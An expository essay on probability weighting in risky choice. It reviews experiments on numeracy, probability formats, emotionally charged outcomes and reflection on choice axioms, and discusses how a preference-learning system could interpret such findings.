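Numerate people's straighter curves may not express what they want either. Someone who can multiply 5% by $100 may answer $5 because the question looks like an arithmetic problem, without considering whether the average is the right guide to a single draw. A learner that concluded this person rejects probability weighting would be mistaking a convenient method for a principle. But calculation can't be the whole explanation. Even highly numerate people have rarely reported working out expected values when researchers asked how they reach their choices, and most of the top scorers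 in Millroth and colleagues' experiment preferred a sure $3,000 to a gamble worth $3,200 on average.

Skill with numbers can even cause mistakes. In one comparison, highly numerate people rated a bet with a small possible loss as more attractive than the same bet without the loss. The small loss apparently gave them something to compare the prize with, which made the prize seem better. So the answers of highly numerate people are not a safe standard for correcting everyone else's.

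A better test would train a randomly chosen half of a group in numeracy and then measure everyone's probability weighting curves. Such a trial seems feasible, because brief practice at adding and subtracting sets of dots has improved people's arithmetic. If training straightened the curve, differences in upbringing or wealth could not explain it, although the training might also teach people to treat every lottery as an arithmetic problem.

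### Changing the format instead of the person

The way a probability is written is easier to change. The same 5% chance can appear as 0.05, as 5 in 100 or as 500 in 10,000. People who attend mainly to the first number may find 500 winning cases more impressive than 5. In one pricing experiment comparing these three formats, the format changed people's estimated responses to both probability and money, and the effect depended on their numeracy. Smaller changes in wording may not matter. Baars and Goedde-Menke found no significant difference between students who read percentages and those who read the same chances as cases out of 100.

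Format can also change how people respond to money. Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie (2018), in *When Payoffs Look Like Probabilities*, offered 145 students a hypothetical choice between a 25% chance of $2,170 and a 20% chance of $2,976, both drawn from a pot of $3,100. When the prizes appeared in dollars, 51% chose the safer gamble. When they appeared as 70% and 96% of the pot, 25% did, although everyone could see how much the pot contained.

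Their explanation is that people notice differences most easily near a landmark on the scale. Percentages have landmarks at 0 and 100, whereas dollar amounts have one only at zero. In a second experiment, with 472 students, the estimated value curve for money flattened as usual when prizes were shown in dollars, but had an inverse-S shape when they were shown as percentages. Müller-Trede and colleagues also reversed the test by describing chances as a number of winning balls instead of a percentage, and people then gave less weight to large chances. *How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting* (2020) extends this idea by arguing that people use more than three landmarks, which vary with the context of the decision.

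If people's valuations of money follow an inverse-S when the amounts are shown as percentages, the shape can't come only from how people feel about risk. But percentages aren't the only cause, because the weighting curve was also an inverse-S in an experiment where people learned their chances by practising shots at large and small targets, though it differed from the curve for matched numerical lotteries.

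These studies avoid the main weakness of comparing people by numeracy. When researchers assign formats at random, the groups should have similar incomes, schooling and attitudes on average, so the format must explain any reliable difference between them. The fall from 51% to 25% implies that at least a quarter of such students would choose differently in the other format, but it doesn't show which ones.

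A preference learner has to model one person, so it should present both formats to that person. Their wealth, education and aims are then the same for both, and no attitude to risk would explain pricing a 5 in 100 chance differently from a 500 in 10,000 chance. The learner should present the two versions some time apart, because the person may otherwise recognise the lottery and repeat the first price. It should also repeat some questions in the same format. If someone's price for a 5% chance varies by $3 within one format, a $3 difference between formats is not evidence that the format had an effect.

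Prices at several probabilities can show whether the curve's flatness or its height has changed. Suppose a person offers $13 for a 5% chance of $100 and $86 for a 95% chance in one format, but $7 and $93 in another. The curve is flatter in the first format, but its height is almost the same. If the prices in the second format were instead $7 and $80, the curve would be lower there but equally flat.

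In a second experiment with 417 people, Petrova and colleagues reduced the distortion of probabilities by adding visual aids, or by stating both how many people win and how many don't. People still had to do the multiplication themselves, so the improvement suggests that part of the difficulty is understanding the probability itself. If a person's curve straightens with such an aid, the learner can show them both sets of prices and ask which it should use.

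## Does the curve change when outcomes carry strong emotion?

Most of the lotteries described so far paid modest sums of money. People also take risks with pain, illness and pleasure, and some psychologists think that strong feelings about an outcome make people respond less to its probability. Several experiments support this for unpleasant outcomes, although a large replication failed to reproduce the result of one of the founding experiments, which was about a kiss. Where emotion does flatten the weighting curve, people aren't necessarily making a mistake, because dread is itself unpleasant and they may sensibly pay to avoid it.

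### Kisses and electric shocks

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that feelings help to produce the weighting curve. They suggested that people feel hope or fear as soon as an outcome becomes possible, and that this feeling changes little as the outcome becomes more likely. They therefore predicted that the curve would be flatter in the middle and steeper at the ends for outcomes that evoke strong feeling (affect-rich) than for affect-poor outcomes of the same monetary value.

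In their first experiment, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Half imagined that they would certainly get whichever they chose, and half imagined a 1% chance of getting it. If people weight a 1% chance in the same way whatever the prize, the weight cancels out:

w(0.01)·u(kiss) > w(0.01)·u($50) only if u(kiss) > u($50)

The two groups should then have made the same choices on average. Instead, seven of the 20 people who were certain to get their prize chose the kiss, compared with 14 of the 20 who had a 1% chance of getting it.

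Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this experiment with 7,218 people. The kiss was chosen by 51% of those who were certain to get their prize and 47% of those with a 1% chance, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original. The original evidence was already weak, since its confidence interval reached almost to zero. The replication leaves little reason to believe in the original effect, though perhaps the kiss meant less to the new participants.

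Klein and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on electric shocks, which had the more striking result. Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of a short, painful but harmless shock, or of a $20 penalty. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reports that the median price was $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance, 1.43 times as much. For the penalty, the price at 99% was 18 times the price at 1%.

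The penalty prices are close to what an ordinary weighting curve implies. With Prelec's function at α = 0.65, applied to the chance of the loss, a 99% chance gets about 14 times the weight of a 1% chance. The shock prices would require an α of about 0.06, which makes the curve almost flat between its ends. But the prices were hypothetical, and different people priced the 1% and 99% chances, so each person had no other probability to compare theirs with.

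Real electric shocks produced a curve much closer to the usual one. In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) gave 37 people in a brain scanner shocks to the foot, after finding the strongest shock each could bear. Participants went through 120 rounds to learn what the shocks felt like, then made 60 choices between a stronger but less likely shock and a weaker but more likely one. The median estimate of the curve's shape was 0.685, close to the 0.69 and 0.70 that earlier studies had found for hypothetical money losses. On this scale, 1 means linear weighting and lower values mean a stronger inverse-S.

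This is good evidence that pain does not always flatten the curve. It is weaker evidence about very unlikely dangers, because the smallest chance of a shock was one in six. The participants had also felt many shocks before choosing, which may have made the shocks less frightening.

### The affect gap

To compare emotional and monetary risks fairly, researchers need sums of money that match how bad each person finds each outcome. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, asked students in Basel how much extra they would pay for a drug without a certain side effect, such as fever, insomnia or memory loss. They used each student's prices to create matching choices about money.

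Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. In one question, the student chooses between a drug with a 15% chance of causing fever and a drug with a 10% chance of causing insomnia. In the matching question, the choice is between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. The average losses are 3 francs and 2.50 francs, so someone who minimizes the average loss should choose the second option both times.

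Pachur and colleagues also tested whether students followed a rule that ignores probability. For side effects, the rule was minimax, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is less bad, here the drug that may cause fever. A second study used pleasant hotel amenities, such as a sea view, and the maximax rule, which means choosing the one whose best outcome is better. In each pair of figures below, the first is for money and the second for the emotional outcomes.

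| Study | Chose the option with the better average | Best described by averaging | Best described by ignoring probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects, 40 students | 61%, 49% | 60%, 30% | 5%, 45% |
| Hotel amenities, 80 students | 84%, 71% | 94%, 59% | 4%, 39% |
| Side effects, 96 students | 72%, 57% | 73%, 20% | 21%, 76% |

Students made different choices in 37% to 46% of the matching pairs. Random answers would also produce many reversals, but these had a clear direction. In 86% to 90% of the reversals where the two rules disagreed, the student followed the average for money and ignored probability for the emotional outcomes.

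In the last study, the students had to click on boxes to see the outcomes and probabilities. For money, they looked at outcomes and probabilities about 5.5 times each per question. For side effects, they looked at outcomes 4.5 times and probabilities 4.0 times. This supports the idea that attention shifts away from probability, but the students weren't ignoring the probabilities completely.

The side-effect choices may also be more sensible than they look. In the example, choosing the drug that may cause fever is right for anyone who finds insomnia more than 1.5 times as bad as fever. The student's prices imply a ratio of only 1.25, but people may be bad at putting a price on insomnia. Pachur and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the prices with ratings of how upset each side effect would make the student. But those ratings ran from 1 to 10, so they could also have understated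 the differences between mild and severe side effects.

### A flatter curve or no weighting at all

People who ignore probabilities can appear to have a very flat weighting curve. In *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015) tried to tell the two apart. They gave each of 82 students 44 choices about side effects and 44 matching choices about money, enough to fit models to each person.

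When Suter and colleagues fitted a weighting curve, it was both flatter and higher for side effects. Their average estimates for the group that saw only the names of the side effects imply these weights on the bad outcome:

| Chance of the bad outcome | Weight for a money loss | Weight for a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 54% |
| 10% | 37% | 73% |
| 50% | 63% | 85% |
| 99% | 94% | 96% |

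Raising the chance from 1% to 99% adds 79 points of weight for money but only 42 for side effects. The students' individual estimates varied widely, so few of them may have had a curve like either of these.

The curve also depends on how strongly the students responded to severity. Every option had only one possible bad outcome, so, as with one-prize tickets, the choices mainly show how much probability mattered relative to severity. In the fitted model, the students responded more strongly to severity for side effects than for money. They may therefore have seemed less sensitive to probability partly because they cared more about avoiding the worse side effect.

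For side effects, the weighting model best described 29% of the students and the minimax rule 31%, while neither described the remaining 40% better than random guessing. For money, the weighting model best described 95% of the same group, and nobody followed minimax. Some students probably stopped using probabilities for side effects, but Suter and colleagues' results don't support treating probability neglect as the normal response to an emotional outcome.

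In the earlier studies, Pachur and colleagues pooled the students' choices and found that the two models described those about side effects roughly equally well. For hotel amenities, the weighting model fitted clearly better than maximax, and the curve was higher than for money but no flatter. The evidence for a flatter curve therefore comes mainly from unpleasant outcomes.

### Feelings or missing numbers?

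Side effects differ from money losses in more than the feelings they evoke. A. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that people can easily combine a probability with a sum of money but not with a kiss or a shock, because neither has a number attached. In one of their experiments, people who had first put a price on an object were as sensitive to the probability of getting it as they were to the probability of getting money. The objects were ordinary consumer goods, so the result may not apply to things people fear.

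If McGraw and his co-authors are right, the affect gap is another case of people struggling to combine probability and payoff, and emotion has little to do with it. Suter and colleagues tested this by showing half of their students the price they had given for each side effect, as in "fever (15 francs)". The prices made no detectable difference to the choices or the fitted curves. This counts against McGraw's explanation, although the students may have ignored a price that seemed a poor description of a fever.

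Suter and colleagues also compared outcomes of the same kind. The sensitivity parameter fell from 0.42 for money losses that evoked weaker feelings to 0.23 for those that evoked stronger ones, and from 0.29 to 0.22 for side effects. These comparisons avoid the difference in format but introduce a difference in size. The median money loss was 15 francs in the weaker-feeling group and 200 in the stronger-feeling group, so the larger stakes alone might have changed the choices.

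Numeracy could help to separate these explanations. If strong feeling stops people from calculating, responses to shocks and money should differ most among numerate people, who normally calculate more. If people respond differently to shocks because shocks come without a number, adding a price should help numerate people, who are best able to use it. If a shock is worse than its stated price, numeracy should make little difference to the gap. Petrova, van der Pligt and Garcia-Retamero examined risk, feeling and numeracy together in a 2014 study, which Suter and colleagues cite as further evidence that the curve has a stronger inverse-S shape for affect-rich outcomes.

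### Three reasons to pay $7

Emotion could make people pay more to avoid a small risk in at least three ways. It could make the outcome itself worse, since a shock may be terrifying as well as painful. It could make the wait unpleasant, even if the shock never comes. Or it could make people focus so much on the shock that they stop considering its probability. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) similarly distinguishes the emotions people expect an outcome to bring from those they feel while deciding.

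Suppose that Farid, Gina and Hugo would each pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock an hour from now:

- Farid finds the shock as bad as losing $700. He weights probabilities linearly, so his price is 700p.
- Gina finds the shock as bad as losing $20, but an hour of dread costs her another $6.80 whatever the probability. Her price is 6.80 + 20p.
- Hugo finds the shock as bad as losing $7. He pictures it happening and pays $7 to avoid any chance of it.

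| Person | Price to avoid a 1% chance | Price to avoid a 99% chance | Value of removing a 1% risk the person never hears about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | $7.00 | $693.00 | $7.00 |
| Gina | $7.00 | $26.60 | $0.20 |
| Hugo | $7.00 | $7.00 | $0.07 |

The last column matters most to a preference learner acting on someone's behalf. If the learner can remove the risk for $5 without telling the person, it should do so for Farid but not for the other two. Gina would feel no dread about a risk she didn't know of. Given how bad Hugo himself thinks the shock is, avoiding a 1% chance of it is worth only seven cents to him, if he cares about average losses.

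Rottenstreich and Hsee's median prices, $7 and $10, show that the typical participant wasn't like Farid. But the prices fit someone like Gina, who would pay $6.97 to avoid the dread and $3.06 to avoid the shock, or someone like Hugo, who gives probability a little attention. It is plausible that dread would depend so little on probability. Pachur and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which people's heart rates before a possible shock were about the same whether its chance was 50% or 100%.

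A weighting curve fitted to Gina's prices would be misleading, because it would give her 0.25 for both insensitivity and pessimism on Abdellaoui and colleagues' indices, even though she knows the probabilities and weights them linearly. A learner that respected her pessimism but corrected her insensitivity would accept one effect of her dread and remove the other.

An experiment on cancer risks gives some evidence about which account applies. Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked law students what they would pay to remove arsenic from drinking water. The cancer risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and some students read a gruesome description of the disease. At Harvard, the average answers were:

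| Cancer risk removed | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |

If the description had only made cancer seem worse, it should have multiplied the amounts students would pay to remove each risk by about the same factor. They would then have offered an average of about $860 to remove the higher risk. If the description had added a fixed amount of dread, that average would have been about $390. The actual figure, $250, is closest to what neglect of probability would produce. But one group had only 13 students, and the highest answer they could give was "$800 or more", so someone willing to pay $200 to remove the smaller risk could not offer ten times as much to remove the larger one.

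### What someone could endorse

Farid's price comes entirely from how bad he finds the shock, so it doesn't need defending as an attitude to risk. He could still be misjudging how bad it would be, so a learner could ask whether he has ever had such a shock, or let him try a mild one, before accepting that avoiding it is worth $700 to him.

Gina can also endorse her price, since an hour of fear is a real harm. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) gives the example of people who refuse to fly because they expect to be anxious on the plane. They may believe their fear isn't entirely rational and still have good reason to avoid feeling it. Endorsing that choice is different from endorsing the fear itself, which many would prefer to lose.

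This makes other remedies possible. If a calming explanation removed Gina's dread, avoiding the 1% risk would be worth only 20 cents to her. Sunstein and Zeckhauser draw a comparison with police on horseback, who may catch fewer criminals than police in squad cars but reassure people more because the horses can be heard at night. Reducing fear can also do more harm than good. They note that airport security might reassure passengers but lead others to drive, which is more dangerous than flying.

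Hugo's price is the hardest to endorse. Sunstein calls probability neglect "quasi-rational" because it makes little sense to treat a 1% chance of harm almost like a 99% chance. He makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign a probability, when focusing on the worst case may be reasonable. That exception doesn't apply to Hugo, because he knows the odds.

Hugo would pay $7 to eliminate either a 1% or a 99% chance of harm, so by the same rule he should pay nothing to reduce a 99% chance to 1%, a conclusion he would probably reject. Farid would pay $686 for that reduction and Gina $19.60. In a discussion paper that shares much of its text with their essay, Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe this side of neglect as a feeling that the harm is "going to happen anyway". If Hugo were asked to price the reduction, he would see both probabilities together and might realise that he cares about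 the difference.

Vivid descriptions can also lead people to offer more than any of these costs would justify. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite a study in which people offered more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against all causes, including terrorism. Someone who dreads terrorism has good reason to want the first policy, but no reason to value it above the second.

### Measuring the difference

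A learner could first ask what a person would pay to avoid a shock that is certain. Farid would offer $700, Gina $26.80 and Hugo $7. Prices at several probabilities would then show whether the person responds to probability, but they could not distinguish Gina from someone who half-ignores it. To do that, the learner needs to change the wait before the draw. If the draw happens immediately, Gina's price for avoiding a 1% chance of a shock should fall towards 20 cents, while Hugo's should stay at $7. Fear ratings collected during a real wait would help to check that Gina's dread exists and that it depends as little on probability as her prices imply.

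The learner can test whether someone is ignoring the probability by making it more prominent and asking again. Pachur and colleagues suggest pictures that show how many people out of a group would suffer the harm. Hugo's price for a 1% chance should fall once he understands the picture, but Farid's should not. A fall in Gina's price would be harder to interpret, because the picture might also calm her.

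Pachur and colleagues note that if fear makes people overweight small probabilities, advisers might try to draw attention away from them, but if fear makes people neglect probabilities, advisers should draw attention to them. If a patient refuses a useful drug because of a 1% chance of memory loss, a learner would need to know whether the patient has ignored the 1% figure, would spend months worrying about the risk, or finds memory loss bad enough to justify refusing.

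## Do people stand by their choices after reflection?

When experimenters show people a conflict in their risky choices, many people revise their choices and many don't. How many revise depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the conflict, so studies of the same principles have reached opposite conclusions. Few studies have measured the weighting curve before and after reflection, and their results don't show that reflection reliably removes insensitivity while leaving pessimism in place.

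### Arguing about a principle

Most of these experiments involve the sure-thing principle, Leonard Savage's version of independence. Savage at first made the usual pair of choices in Allais's problem, which violates the principle. He then reversed one of the choices and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices, then showed them arguments for and against their choices. Few changed their minds, as Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) note in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. In a second experiment, people read the arguments before choosing. They found the argument against the principle more convincing, but most of them obeyed the principle in Allais's problem, a result that Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) call puzzling in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*.

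Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, revisited the question with 147 people and real payments. They presented the case for the sure-thing principle to see whether this "preaching" would lead people to obey it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, report that participants often kept the choices that violated the principle and considered them reasonable in context. Small samples and imaginary money therefore don't explain why Slovic and Tversky saw so few revisions.

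### Choosing the rule first

Without presenting any arguments, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked 110 people, mostly students, which rules they wanted their choices to follow, and later showed them where they had broken those rules. Coloured circles stood for lotteries with prizes from $0 to $30. The transitivity rule, for example, was that someone who chooses blue over orange and orange over green will also choose blue over green. Participants could let a rule make a future choice for them or make that choice themselves. They then chose between actual lotteries that the experimenters had picked to provoke violations.

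About 85% of participants selected each of the six standard rules, and about 11% selected each rule's opposite, which the experimenters had included as a control. Selecting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. When participants saw that their lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or do nothing. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts, dropped the rule in 13% and left 37% unresolved.

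Most of these conflicts are unrelated to probability weighting. Someone who follows rank-dependent utility exactly, with any weighting curve, will obey four of the six rules, including transitivity and stochastic dominance. Stochastic dominance means never choosing an option that has a lower chance than the alternative of reaching some amounts and no higher chance of reaching any amount. The other two rules, independence and the closely related branch independence, conflict with a curved weighting function. The table shows what people did after breaking the independence rule or its opposite, and includes a later online experiment with 500 people.

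| Rule that the person had selected | Conflicts | Left both unchanged | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

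The online participants were as willing to change their choices to fit an absurd rule as to fit independence. So when someone revises a choice to fit independence, we can't infer that they have recognised a mistake. They may want to keep to a rule they have already picked. A later reanalysis of the laboratory data and a new experiment on 451 people support this reading. They found evidence that people see violations of transitivity as mistakes, but no such evidence for independence.

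People still find independence appealing in the abstract. Among online participants, 75% selected it and 25% its opposite, and those who selected the opposite tended to understand the instructions less well.

Nielsen and Rehbeck tested how carefully the online participants thought, using questions with a tempting wrong answer. When their choices conflicted with independence, people with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% of cases, compared with 36% for people with below-average scores. They dropped the rule in 30% of cases, compared with 17%. If violating independence were a mistake that careful thought corrects, the higher scorers should have changed their choices more often. The evidence is only a correlation, but it suggests that some people who thought harder decided the rule was wrong.

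### The opposite result from a similar experiment

Herweg and colleagues changed this design and reached a different conclusion. They left out the absurd rules and called the remaining ones "choice assistants". Participants reviewed all their choices related to a rule together, including those that didn't conflict with it. They also saw what each option would pay for every number the computer might draw, so that they could see what they might regret.

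One pair of lotteries shows why regret matters. Both offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first adds a 42% chance of €9 and the second only a 38% chance, so the first is better. However, on 20 of the 100 numbers that can be drawn, the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. In an earlier experiment with prizes of £10 and £3, 42% of people chose the worse lottery. No increasing probability-weighting curve can explain that choice, but people may have wanted to avoid the regret of getting nothing when the other lottery would have paid the large prize.

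Herweg and colleagues' main analysis covers 237 participants in Bonn and four principles. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up selecting the principle and making all the related choices fit it. They called it intentional if the person had not selected the principle in the end and still violated it. They left other combinations unclassified, such as selecting the principle but continuing to violate it. About 70% of the classified violations were intentional.

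| Principle | Selected at the start | Intentional share of clear violations | The same share among people who selected the principle at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 83% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 73% | 43% |
| Same choice between equivalent lotteries | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 91% | 63% |

Branch independence is the only one of the four that conflicts with rank-dependent utility. It requires the choice to stay the same when a prize that both options offer with the same probability is replaced in both by another prize, as happens with tickets 12 to 100 in Allais's problem. Going by the percentages, 58 people violated it intentionally and six by mistake. About 30 others violated it at first, but their later behavior was hard to classify.

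These figures probably overstate how many people reject the principles. About 70% of the intentional violations came from people who had not selected the principle at the start and never changed their minds. Someone may turn down a choice assistant without rejecting the principle behind it, because they prefer to make their own decisions, don't understand the diagram, or expect to obey the principle without help. Such a person could then leave everything unchanged out of boredom and count as an intentional violator.

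Nielsen and Rehbeck's design has the opposite weakness. People could revise their choices only if they had already selected the rule, so the design could not count anyone who disliked the rule from the start as rejecting it. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data in the same way, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each principle (last column). Most of the clear violations of branch independence were still intentional, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

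### Why the presentation matters

The two experiments also differed in how many people initially accepted the principles. In the first, 82% selected branch independence, compared with 40% in Bonn. The absurd rules may have made the standard ones look more sensible. The diagrams and participants also differed, so we can't tell how much the absurd rules contributed.

The abstract rule "If you prefer A to B, keep preferring A when both change in the same way" sounds like common sense until someone imagines turning down a certain million and getting nothing. An argument about a particular lottery brings that disappointment to mind. People can sincerely accept the general rule and still want an exception in the particular case, so a preference learner should collect judgments about both.

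Selecting a rule first also puts pressure on participants to be consistent. Someone who has said they want to follow a rule, and then reads that they broke it, may change a choice to avoid looking foolish. Participants' revisions of their choices to fit absurd rules give a rough idea of how strong this pressure can be, though confusion probably contributed too. Describing the rule as a "choice assistant", or reviewing choices that already fit it, may reduce the pressure without removing it.

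Tiredness has the opposite effect. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at the last, a difference that could be chance. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, people selected more rules and so faced more conflicts, and the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%. If a learner presents someone with twenty conflicts in a row, it may misclassify choices the person was too tired to revise as choices they stand by.

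The display format seems to matter less for the share of violations that are intentional. Herweg and colleagues gave 112 other people a plain list of prizes and probabilities, which no longer lined up the outcomes that might cause regret. Nobody chose a clearly worse lottery in this format, but 86% of the clear violations of branch independence were still intentional.

### Showing people their own answers side by side

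Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 students to make hypothetical choices between retirement investments, often presenting the same investments in different ways. When someone's answers to two versions differed, the experimenters showed both together and, without stating any principle, asked whether it made sense for the choices to differ or whether they should be the same. People could then keep both answers, change one or change both.

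Suppose a person gets nothing unless a coin comes up heads. If it does, they can either take $50 for certain or toss again for a 50% chance of $100. Looking only at that later decision, the person in the example values the second toss at $45.47 and takes the $50. The two plans can also be presented as simple lotteries, a 50% chance of $50 and a 25% chance of $100. The same person values these at $22.74 and $29.04, so they choose the chance of $100. If they commit to that plan and the first coin comes up heads, they will want to switch to the $50. Showing people both versions together lets them see this consequence of how they weight probabilities, without anyone having to explain the independence axiom.

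Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, the procedure reduced inconsistent answers from 22.4% of possible cases at the start to 8.4% at the end. For comparisons between two-stage lotteries and their simple equivalents, the rate fell from 26.1% to 8.9%. Some of the inconsistency returned between the two sessions, so the effects of the first round of reflection lasted only in part.

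Pressure to change answers probably doesn't explain all of this. The experimenters also asked people to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed, and people changed these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46% for pairs that disagreed. So people don't change answers merely because someone asks them to reconsider. They may still have changed conflicting answers to look consistent, since that motive would give them no reason to change answers that already agreed.

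A better check is whether people settled on the same answers in both sessions. Someone who only wanted to remove contradictions could resolve them one way in the first session and the opposite way in the second. Before reconsideration, 68.1% of choices matched across sessions, compared with 72.2% after it. The increase is reliable but small, so reflection seems to have brought people only slightly closer to stable preferences.

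When students revised their choices, they said in 46% of cases that their first choice had been a mistake, and in 38% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as signs of a better-understood preference, but the second answer could also mean that the procedure created a preference the student didn't have. Students who kept different answers usually said that the two situations really were different.

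Reflection did not clearly change how cautious people were. In a statistical model of the choices, most of the change came from a drop of about 70% in the variance of random error, and average risk aversion showed no systematic change. But the model assumes expected utility, so it can't separate a curved utility function from a pessimistic weighting curve. The lotteries also used only probabilities of 25% and 50%, to make them easy to understand, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would stand by paying $13 for a 5% chance of $100.

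### Giving people more time

In *Additional deliberation reduces pessimism*, Gawryluk and Krawczyk (2019) measured the weighting curve before and after a moment's thought by having people in Warsaw price each lottery twice. Participants saw an urn with eight balls and the prizes for different colours, and had a minute to name a price and revise it once. The price that counted was the one in place at a randomly chosen second of that minute, so participants had reason to answer quickly and then correct the answer. The typical first price took about six seconds and the final one 10 to 13. After the researchers excluded people who had often named the highest or lowest possible price, 151 remained, of whom 113 had priced the lotteries twice and 38 had priced them once without time pressure.

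In some rounds the urn held one ball of each of eight colours, so people knew the odds. In others they did not know how many balls of each colour it held. The table gives the median estimates of Prelec's α (lower means flatter) and β (higher means more pessimistic).

| Estimate | First price | Final price | p-value for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known odds, α | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Known odds, β | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.12 |
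| Unknown odds, α | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Unknown odds, β | 1.26 | 1.21 | 0.002 |

Pessimism fell reliably only when people didn't know the odds, and insensitivity didn't change reliably in either case. The fall in pessimism was small; these estimates imply that the decision weight on an even chance rose from about 39% to 41% when the odds were unknown. With known odds, the weights on some of the larger chances increased, but not enough for a reliable change in the overall height of the curve.

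This is the opposite of what we'd expect if pessimism were a considered attitude and insensitivity a hasty mistake. Gawryluk and Krawczyk had predicted that thinking longer would make people more sensitive to probability. But their results are weak evidence on whether insensitivity would survive serious reflection, because most people added only a few seconds of thought and kept 77% of their first prices. The typical curve for known odds was also nearly straight from the start, which left little insensitivity to remove. And becoming less pessimistic about unknown odds doesn't show that people would give up their pessimism about known ones.

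Other studies of time pressure disagree with each other. Gawryluk and Krawczyk cite one by Aurélien Baillon and co-workers, in which time pressure made people less sensitive to likelihood but no more averse to unknown odds. In an international study with more than 1,700 participants, time pressure made people more cautious about 50-50 chances of gains. Diana Young and co-workers found the reverse when people priced lotteries. The wording of their question may explain that result. Young's team asked for the smallest amount people would accept instead of the lottery, and someone in a hurry might name a high figure to be safe. Gawryluk and Krawczyk asked how much the lottery was worth.

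### Choosing repeatedly with feedback

People can also reflect by seeing what their choices lead to. The economist Charles Plott proposed that people have consistent preferences but discover them only through thought and experience, an idea called the discovered preference hypothesis. If he is right, the weighting curve should change with practice and better reflect what people want.

Van de Kuilen (2009), in *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis*, tested this with 62 people. When participants made repeated choices and saw the result after each one, their weighting curves moved significantly towards a straight line. The curves did not straighten without immediate feedback, so practice alone was not enough. Benjamin and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their review of repeated-choice experiments. People generally moved closer to expected utility,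 in some cases only if they experienced the outcomes, but substantial departures usually remained.

This is better evidence against a fixed weighting curve than the revisions in the axiom experiments, because nobody told the participants which principle to follow. It is still unclear whether they came to prefer a straight curve. Feedback may have corrected a poor sense of likelihood, or it may have drawn their attention away from rare outcomes that hadn't come up. Someone who plays a 5% ticket 20 times has a 36% chance of never winning. They may then offer less than $13 because they are discouraged, even if they still understand and value the chance of winning.

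In another experiment, people who received feedback after each choice gave small probabilities less weight than people who received none, although both groups could read the exact odds throughout. The feedback group's decision weights also moved towards the stated probabilities. But small samples can hide an inverse-S curve, so a straighter curve after feedback could come from two errors that partly cancel.

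An experimenter could test this by giving feedback that matches the stated odds exactly, such as one win in 20 draws, and varying when the win occurs. If the curve straightens whether the win comes early or late, discouragement and forgetting are less likely to be the cause. The experimenter could then show people their first and last prices together and ask which they prefer. If someone chooses the later price and can explain why, a learner has more reason to trust it than if the price only drifted during the session.

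### Rejecting independence and keeping the curve

Firmly rejecting independence does not amount to endorsing an inverse-S curve. Suppose two people have utility proportional to money. Both make the usual choices in an Allais-type problem and defend them after hearing the arguments. One has the inverse-S curve from the running example, and the other has the convex curve w(p) = p². The table shows what each would pay to increase the chance of winning $100 by five percentage points.

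| Improvement in the chance of winning | Average gain | Price with the inverse-S curve | Price with the convex curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 5% | $5.00 | $13.00 | $0.25 |
| 45% to 50% | $5.00 | $3.32 | $4.75 |
| 95% to 100% | $5.00 | $13.50 | $9.75 |

Both people pay extra for certainty but disagree completely about long shots, so a learner can't tell from their defence of the Allais choices which curve to use. A third person might reject the principle because of regret, without weighting probabilities at all.

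Showing people the prices they offer would be more informative. Someone with the inverse-S curve could see that they offer $13 for the first five points and $3.32 for five points in the middle, and then say whether they want to keep both prices. None of the experiments on axioms asked people to judge the shape of their curve in this way.

Reflection can also leave a choice unchanged because the person still misperceives the probabilities. David maximizes expected utility but believes that a 5% chance is 13%. Suppose he sincerely accepts independence, yet takes a sure $50 over a 50% chance of $100 and prefers a 25% chance of $100 to a 50% chance of $50. An experimenter can point out that the second pair only halves the chances in the first. But to David the 50% chance feels like 45% and the 25% chance feels like 29%, which is much more than half of 45%. Each choice looks right to him, so he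 may keep both and still accept independence, even though together they violate it.

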